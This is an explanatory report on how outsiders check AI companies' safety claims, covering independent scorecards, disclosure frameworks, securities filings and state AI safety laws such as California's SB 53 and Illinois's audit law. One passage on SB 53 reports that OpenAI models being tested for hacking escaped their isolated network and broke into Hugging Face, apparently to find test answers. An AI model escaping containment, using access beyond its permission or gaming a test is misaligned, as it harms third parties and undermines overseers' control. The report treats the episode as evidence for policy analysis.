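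Part of the Gujarat design could work for AI without an agreed measure of safety. An accreditation body could have a second team repeat a randomly chosen fifth of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, without telling the first auditor beforehand. Both teams would look at the same records and interview the same staff, and the body could compare the problems they reported. Auditors are likely to take more care when they know an accreditation body is watching, so unannounced repeats would be a better test than observed audits of whether certification bodies report what they find. Repeat audits wouldn't catch a company that had set itself a lenient safety limit and kept to it.

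## What have independent scorecards found when they compared promises with evidence?

Because there is no agreed measure of safety, outsiders who compare AI companies mostly compare what the companies have published. In the most detailed check of this kind, researchers found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised, with large differences between companies. The results depend heavily on how the scorers word each question.

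### Turning a vague promise into a yes-or-no question

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. Apple joined them in 2024. Most of the commitments set no standard that a company could clearly fail. In one, companies "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research, without saying how much would be enough.

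Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They divided the sentence about safety research into four: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They wrote criteria for each indicator. To pass on trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

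Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 decisions. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 decisions (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with 13%, or four points. Google scored 77% and Microsoft 73%.

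A zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that it had kept it. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The average score there was 17%, but a company might guard its weights well and say little about how. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%. The gap matches one company, Palantir, which gets no points in the text and full marks in the table.)

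Some points came too easily. Anthropic got all four points for watermarking because it doesn't make audio or images, so it had nothing to mark. Other indicators were so loose that nearly everyone passed:

| Indicator | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
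| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

One of Apple's four points was for advancing safety research. Amazon earned the same point by developing and sharing safety tools, so a company didn't need a body of published papers. OpenAI earned it even though it had dissolved its superalignment team that year. Adobe didn't earn it because Wang and colleagues didn't count its fairness research as safety research, although Google's own count of 300 papers would probably include such work. If 12 of 16 companies can truthfully say that they advance safety research, that claim does little to help readers choose between them.

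The indicator for safety evaluations separates companies much better because it requires a particular kind of document. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI passed. Google did not earn the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Its later counts of red-team exercises wouldn't have earned the point either, because that indicator requires results.

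Some companies had already scored themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They could also be lenient. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnership with the child-protection group Thorn, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

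### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information. But removing the two indicators behind those points for every company only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30.

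Having more time doesn't seem to explain it either. All six members signed the commitments in the first round, in July 2023, so they had slightly longer to publish evidence. But the only other company in that round, Inflection, scored 37%, below the 45% average for companies that signed two months later. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one company.

Company size doesn't explain the scores well either. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic is far smaller and came second. A company's line of business probably matters more than its size. The commitments suit companies that build the most capable models, and Wang and colleagues point out that promises about model weights make little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

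The Forum's entry rules also require published safety guidelines, so its members were likely to do well on a scorecard based on publications. They may well have behaved better than other companies too, but the scores can't show this because good conduct earned points only when a company wrote about it.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute used expert judgement instead of yes-or-no answers in its summer 2026 index. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave nine companies letter grades, with each expert grading the domains they knew about. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

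| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | C- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | C- | F | 4 |
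| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F | 0 |

Microsoft isn't among the nine. Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute lists the company's grade as a C+ in one part of the index and a C in another.

The last column is the main evidence for the indicator "Technical AI Safety Research". It counts work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models with the wrong goals, and excludes model cards and capabilities research. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it. Google DeepMind's total of 40 is much smaller than Google's "more than 300", but it covers fewer years and uses a much narrower definition. Readers can open the list and dispute individual entries.

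Anthropic had the most publications but got a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grade also depended on three other indicators, including whether the company had published a strategy for keeping such systems under control. The institute found no explicit public strategy at any of the nine companies.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Part of its evidence is political, such as the gap between the safety concerns that Google DeepMind's chief executive expresses in public and Google's position on regulation. That gap is a good reason to distrust speeches, but it is weak evidence of how carefully engineers test a model.

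The evidence from the companies' safety frameworks is stronger. In the first version of its framework, Google said it "would put on hold further deployment or development" of dangerous models. In the second, it said that its response "may involve" a pause. The institute found no such commitment in the third version or in the latest one, from April 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Google didn't break its pledge by rewriting it, but someone who reads only the latest version wouldn't know that the pledge had existed.

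### What is wrong with the grades

The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C came from seven people who agreed or from an average of As and Fs. Fixed weights also have problems. Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for joining a forum and one point for publishing its safety evaluations, even though these achievements are far from equal.

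Another objection is that the publisher campaigns on AI risk. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes the institute as an organisation that "campaigns against the dangers of AI". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey.

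A company could reasonably refuse to answer the survey or have its chief executive sign the statement without being any less safe. But these two indicators can't explain most of the ranking. They are two of the ten in the information-sharing domain, which is a sixth of the overall score. If an expert weighted all ten equally, the two together would add about 0.14 points at most, far less than the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. They could affect the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, because Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

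The survey probably affected the grades in other ways, because the experts also used companies' answers as evidence on subjects such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Using the answers this way is easier to defend, since they contain information that wasn't otherwise public.

The choice of domains has a bigger effect. The institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety, yet this domain counts for a sixth of the score, and every company did badly in it. Without it, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at a C. The top three would remain in the same order. Someone who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival might therefore reject the low grades but still accept much of the ranking.

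### Falling transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, which makes its scores easier to interpret. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt for many products. Researchers score the companies that build them on 100 indicators, including what the companies disclose about training data, computing power and use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

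The fall partly reflects changes in the index. The researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of them low: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 48 to 50.

Even so, some companies seem to have become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Google's score fell by less than ten points, but like OpenAI and Amazon, it got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

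IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, even with the harder questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes such differences in companies' scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index repeats the fall from 58 to 40 rather than measuring it again. It adds that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but few report results on responsible-AI tests. That fits the White House scorecard, in which all 16 companies described what their models could do but only five reported safety evaluations.

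### Asking every company the same questions

The OECD makes companies' disclosures easier to compare by fixing the questions in advance in its reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process. Readers can see which questions a company avoided and which companies never answered at all. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed substantive answers by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

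The questions can also bring out useful details. When asked how it uses independent experts to assess risks, Google answered that some of the outside groups testing Gemini 1.5 worked full-time, while others spent one or two days a week on it. Google's 2026 report has no such detail for Gemini 3.

The OECD asks companies good questions, but a company can answer them without saying much. The OECD asked when and how testing takes place in secure environments, and Google's answer began, "Testing is performed in appropriately secured environments." It also asked what caveats apply to the company's measurements of risk, and Google described its tests and its rewards for outside researchers without naming a caveat. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so readers can at least compare them with other companies' answers. Readers would learn more if the OECD also asked for figures in a common format,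 such as the number of days each outside group had with a model before release.

### A late safety report

Promises are easiest to check when they involve a date. Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

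Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro less than a year later. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes what happened next. PauseAI campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI and published the lawmakers' letter, but the main dates in its account match Nolan's.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Made an "experimental" version free for anyone to use, with no safety results |
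| 3 April | Said that it hadn't published a model card because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a six-page model card that didn't mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added that outsiders had tested the model, without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer report |

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute. But according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, Google also said that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it publicly. Someone who read only the spokesperson's statement would probably have assumed that the government testers saw the model before its release.

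Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the promise to assess risks before deployment sets no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that promise. Google has a weaker case on the promise to explain outsiders' involvement, because in April it didn't answer reporters who asked whether the government institute had taken part. It answered in August, five months after the release. That promise sets no deadline either, but such a late explanation is of little use to people deciding whether to trust a new model.

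In August Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers, the same three evaluators it lists in its 2026 report. Public pressure may have led Google to start naming them, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety results on a set timetable, and to name the testers and give the dates of their work. Anyone could check Google's next release against those terms. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google made a looser offer in April, to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic pointed out that this might leave specialised versions of a model without their own results, although they can behave quite differently from the original.

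The case also shows how quickly a score can go out of date. Wang and colleagues had based Google's point for reporting safety evaluations on its main model at the end of 2024. Less than three months later, Google released a more capable model without reporting any safety evaluations.

### Silence and misconduct look alike

On the White House scorecard, a company that tests its models for months but publishes nothing would get a zero for safety evaluations, the same as a company that doesn't test at all. A company that ran a few easy tests and described them well could get the point. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar problem with its own index, saying that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

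Scorecards based on disclosure reward companies whose staff write good documents. This is partly desirable, since outsiders can't check a document that doesn't exist. But a company can also raise its score by writing a page for each indicator it failed, without changing how it builds or tests anything. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports so that every company could control its own score. This was fair to the companies, but it meant that a score couldn't fall when a journalist discovered a broken promise.

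Companies can do well on one scorecard and badly on another. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments but was in the bottom two of the six companies covered by all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM led the index by a wide margin but scored 53% on the commitments. The scorecards cover different dates and subjects, so these results don't contradict each other, but a company could truthfully advertise whichever result suited it.

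Evidence that companies don't control can change how they rank. In the current-harms domain, the institute's experts considered results from outside safety benchmarks, reported incidents and court cases. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-, although Meta did slightly better on information sharing. One expert cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. But court cases and incident reports usually come after the harm, so they are little help in checking before a launch whether a company has done the testing it promised.

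## What changes when a false or unaudited safety statement is against the law?

A legal penalty makes a safety statement more reliable only if the statement is specific enough to be false and someone has access to the facts needed to check it. American law has long banned deceptive claims, including claims about AI. Since January 2026, California has also banned misleading statements about the most serious risks from the most capable models. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

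### General law on deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies and advisers tell investors. Both agencies have brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI:

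| Company | Claim | The agency's case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to help choose investments | It didn't have the AI capabilities it described | $225,000 penalty |
| IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software (FTC, 2024) | Its software had no racial or gender bias | It lacked the evidence to say so | No fine; an order against unsupported claims |
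| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | The detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | No fine; an order against unsupported claims |

All three companies settled. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the settlement order.

IntelliVision's claim would fit in a responsible-AI report. The FTC only had to prove that the company had no good reason to say its software was unbiased, not that the software was biased. A reader of a voluntary report, however, usually has to find evidence against the company.

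Most sentences in such reports would be much harder to challenge in court. No measurement could show that Google doesn't take "a scientific approach to mapping AI risks", and American courts treat language that vague as puffery, which no sensible person relies on. A count of safety papers could be false, but it would be difficult to show that the number had changed a customer's decision. A promise isn't a deception just because the company later breaks it. To win a case over OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power, a regulator would probably have to show that OpenAI didn't mean to keep the pledge when it made it, or misstated a fact at the time.

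A lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows which kinds of statements courts let shareholders sue over. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those reports, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people when it already has. The court didn't let them sue over Alphabet's vaguer statements of commitment. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million.

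### Why a share prospectus carries more weight

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. This statement carries a kind of liability that a responsibility report does not. People who buy the shares can sue over a material error or omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

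Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore better evidence than the same words on the company's website. But the SEC doesn't vouch for it, and Anthropic must state on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Unlike the annual accounts, which an accounting firm must audit, the passages on safety don't have to be audited.

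Some parts of a prospectus are also stronger evidence than others. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is no easier to disprove in a prospectus than anywhere else. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the section includes an "existential risk to humanity". Companies have a good reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders can't easily complain later about a risk they were told of. A warning of catastrophe in this section is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, thought the company mentioned existential risk only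 briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

A dated statement about the company's present situation is more useful, and Anthropic soon added one. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, mainly to add third-quarter accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment also added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days after the filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the definition.

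The warning came three days before METR published its critical review, although Anthropic had probably already read the review to redact it. The filings don't show why the wording changed. But since the Alphabet ruling, a company's lawyers have a strong reason to replace "may" with "has" as soon as the facts require it, a reason they don't have with a voluntary report.

Even so, Anthropic writes and revises the definition itself, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Securities law can punish a false statement about whether the company has crossed its threshold, but it doesn't set the threshold. Investors' right to sue also depends on the version of the registration statement in force when the shares go on sale, and Anthropic was still revising that statement on 17 November, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

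### What California and New York require

Securities law largely leaves companies to decide which safety matters are important to investors. Two state laws specify what developers must publish. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect in January 2027.

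California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* share most of their wording. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most of the duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets its danger thresholds and how it secures its models against theft. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

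Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

| | California | New York |
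|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk, its management, or a large developer's compliance with its framework | The same |
| Exception | Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
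| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so an honest but careless statement wouldn't qualify. The law also forbids smaller developers of these models from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

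Most of the claims on Google's 2025 summary page would fall outside the ban, because a false number of papers or a misleading description of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not in itself a statement about catastrophic risk. Google's February 2026 claim that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its Frontier Safety Framework is different, because it concerns whether the company follows its framework. Nothing suggests that the claim is false, but if it were, California's attorney general could now sue Google over it.

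The rule on timing might have changed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made free to the public three weeks before publishing a model card. If the model was large enough for the law to cover it, Google would have had to publish its risk summaries by the day of release. Google called the release "experimental", and the laws do exempt models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, but it would be hard to argue that this exemption covers a model anyone could use.

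Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its framework, as several did when they dropped their pledges to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers at least no longer have to compare versions to discover that something changed.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was almost $17 billion. A court case would probably do more damage than the fine, through publicity and the internal documents it brought out.

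### The first complaints

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without special safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The framework required them for any model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety work, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had given that rating.

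OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown this ability in its tests. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

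Under SB 53, OpenAI could be accused separately of misdescribing its compliance and of failing to follow its framework. It could defend itself against the first accusation by showing that its reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. The statute has no such defence for the second, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether a case is pending.

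A more serious event in July 2026 exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters on some models to test how well the models could hack. They escaped their isolated network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

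KQED says SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the harm was far below the catastrophic level. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test, but that is arguable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A prosecutor would still have to show that the models had used deception and that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

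OpenAI published an account anyway, but another company might not have. Even a mandatory report would have gone to California's emergency office and stayed out of public records. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

Older laws may reach further in a case like this. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI in August that it "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection statutes. They told it to preserve 11 categories of documents, including its procedures for keeping tests safe and any concerns raised about safeguards. If a case followed, a court could compare those records with OpenAI's public statements. The Florida Attorney General has already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive and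 unfair practices. The accusations in both the letter and the lawsuit are unproven.

### Employees who know what happened

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company followed its internal rules, so they depend largely on the people who work there to tell them. For example, the reports that OpenAI's superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised came from unnamed people familiar with the team.

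SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and may not use a contract to stop them. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and generally share the reports with directors every quarter.

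The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. These special protections don't cover outside testers or an employee who goes to a journalist. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

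Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. It also presents the Illinois law's anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries as going beyond California's law, but that law, SB 53, already requires all three.

### Audits required by law

Companies still write all the documents that California and New York require them to publish. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit. The first audits are due from January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

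The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Lawmakers tried to limit this conflict of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, reports that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and the summaries of the law mention no random assignment or repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

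Auditors will see far more than readers do because, according to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the lead auditor must sign the report, which must cover any conflicts of interest.

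This is assurance, and unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it produces a public report. But it has the same basic limit, because the auditor checks whether the company complied, not whether its danger thresholds are sensible.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, involves outsiders earlier. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. For the most capable models, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before release and to have independent evaluators test the model. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The company picks the evaluators here too. The AI Office gets the full report, but the public gets at most a summary, and only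 if publishing it would help assess or reduce the risks.

The EU's penalties are much larger. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the regulator's requests for information. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

### How deep an audit goes

An "audit" could mean two weeks with a finished model or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and a large group of co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between audits. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers do today. At levels 2 and 3, they see progressively more non-public information about the company and take less of what it says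 on trust. Level 4 requires continuous access, deep enough to catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors, and is meant to be reliable enough to support an international treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

METR's September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mostly on Anthropic's own scores, looks like level 1. Its later assessment of Anthropic's research went considerably deeper but covered only one question, and Anthropic could refuse requests for information, so it was well short of level 4. The Illinois standard of "reasonably necessary" access could fit several levels, so the first few auditors will probably greatly influence how it is interpreted.

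### Costs and side effects

Audits at this depth take a lot of skilled work. METR's assessment of one claim at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Giving the same attention to each of the ten subjects in a safety framework would take around six person-years per company each year. The largest developers can easily afford that. Finding qualified auditors is harder, because many people with the right skills work for the developers or hope to. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to train them, but that is only about a year and a half.

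Trade secrets are a reason to withhold material from the public, but not from an auditor. California and New York let a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can't check whether a redaction was justified, but investigators could later ask for the original.

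Legal exposure may also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that if a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty, companies are safest not discussing the subject. The State of AI, a small news site, saw a similar problem for Anthropic's prospectus, where frank language about the danger would help anyone who later sued, but mild language would contradict what the company's own researchers say in public.

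The state laws partly prevent companies from saying less to avoid liability. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest mistakes. Blog posts and interviews have no required subjects, and a cautious lawyer might cut the most informative sentences from them first.

A company can also meet its duty to publish with wording that is hard to violate. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Google had loosened its pledge to pause work on dangerous models before SB 53 existed, but companies now have a new reason to prefer loose wording, because they can be penalized for not complying with their own frameworks.
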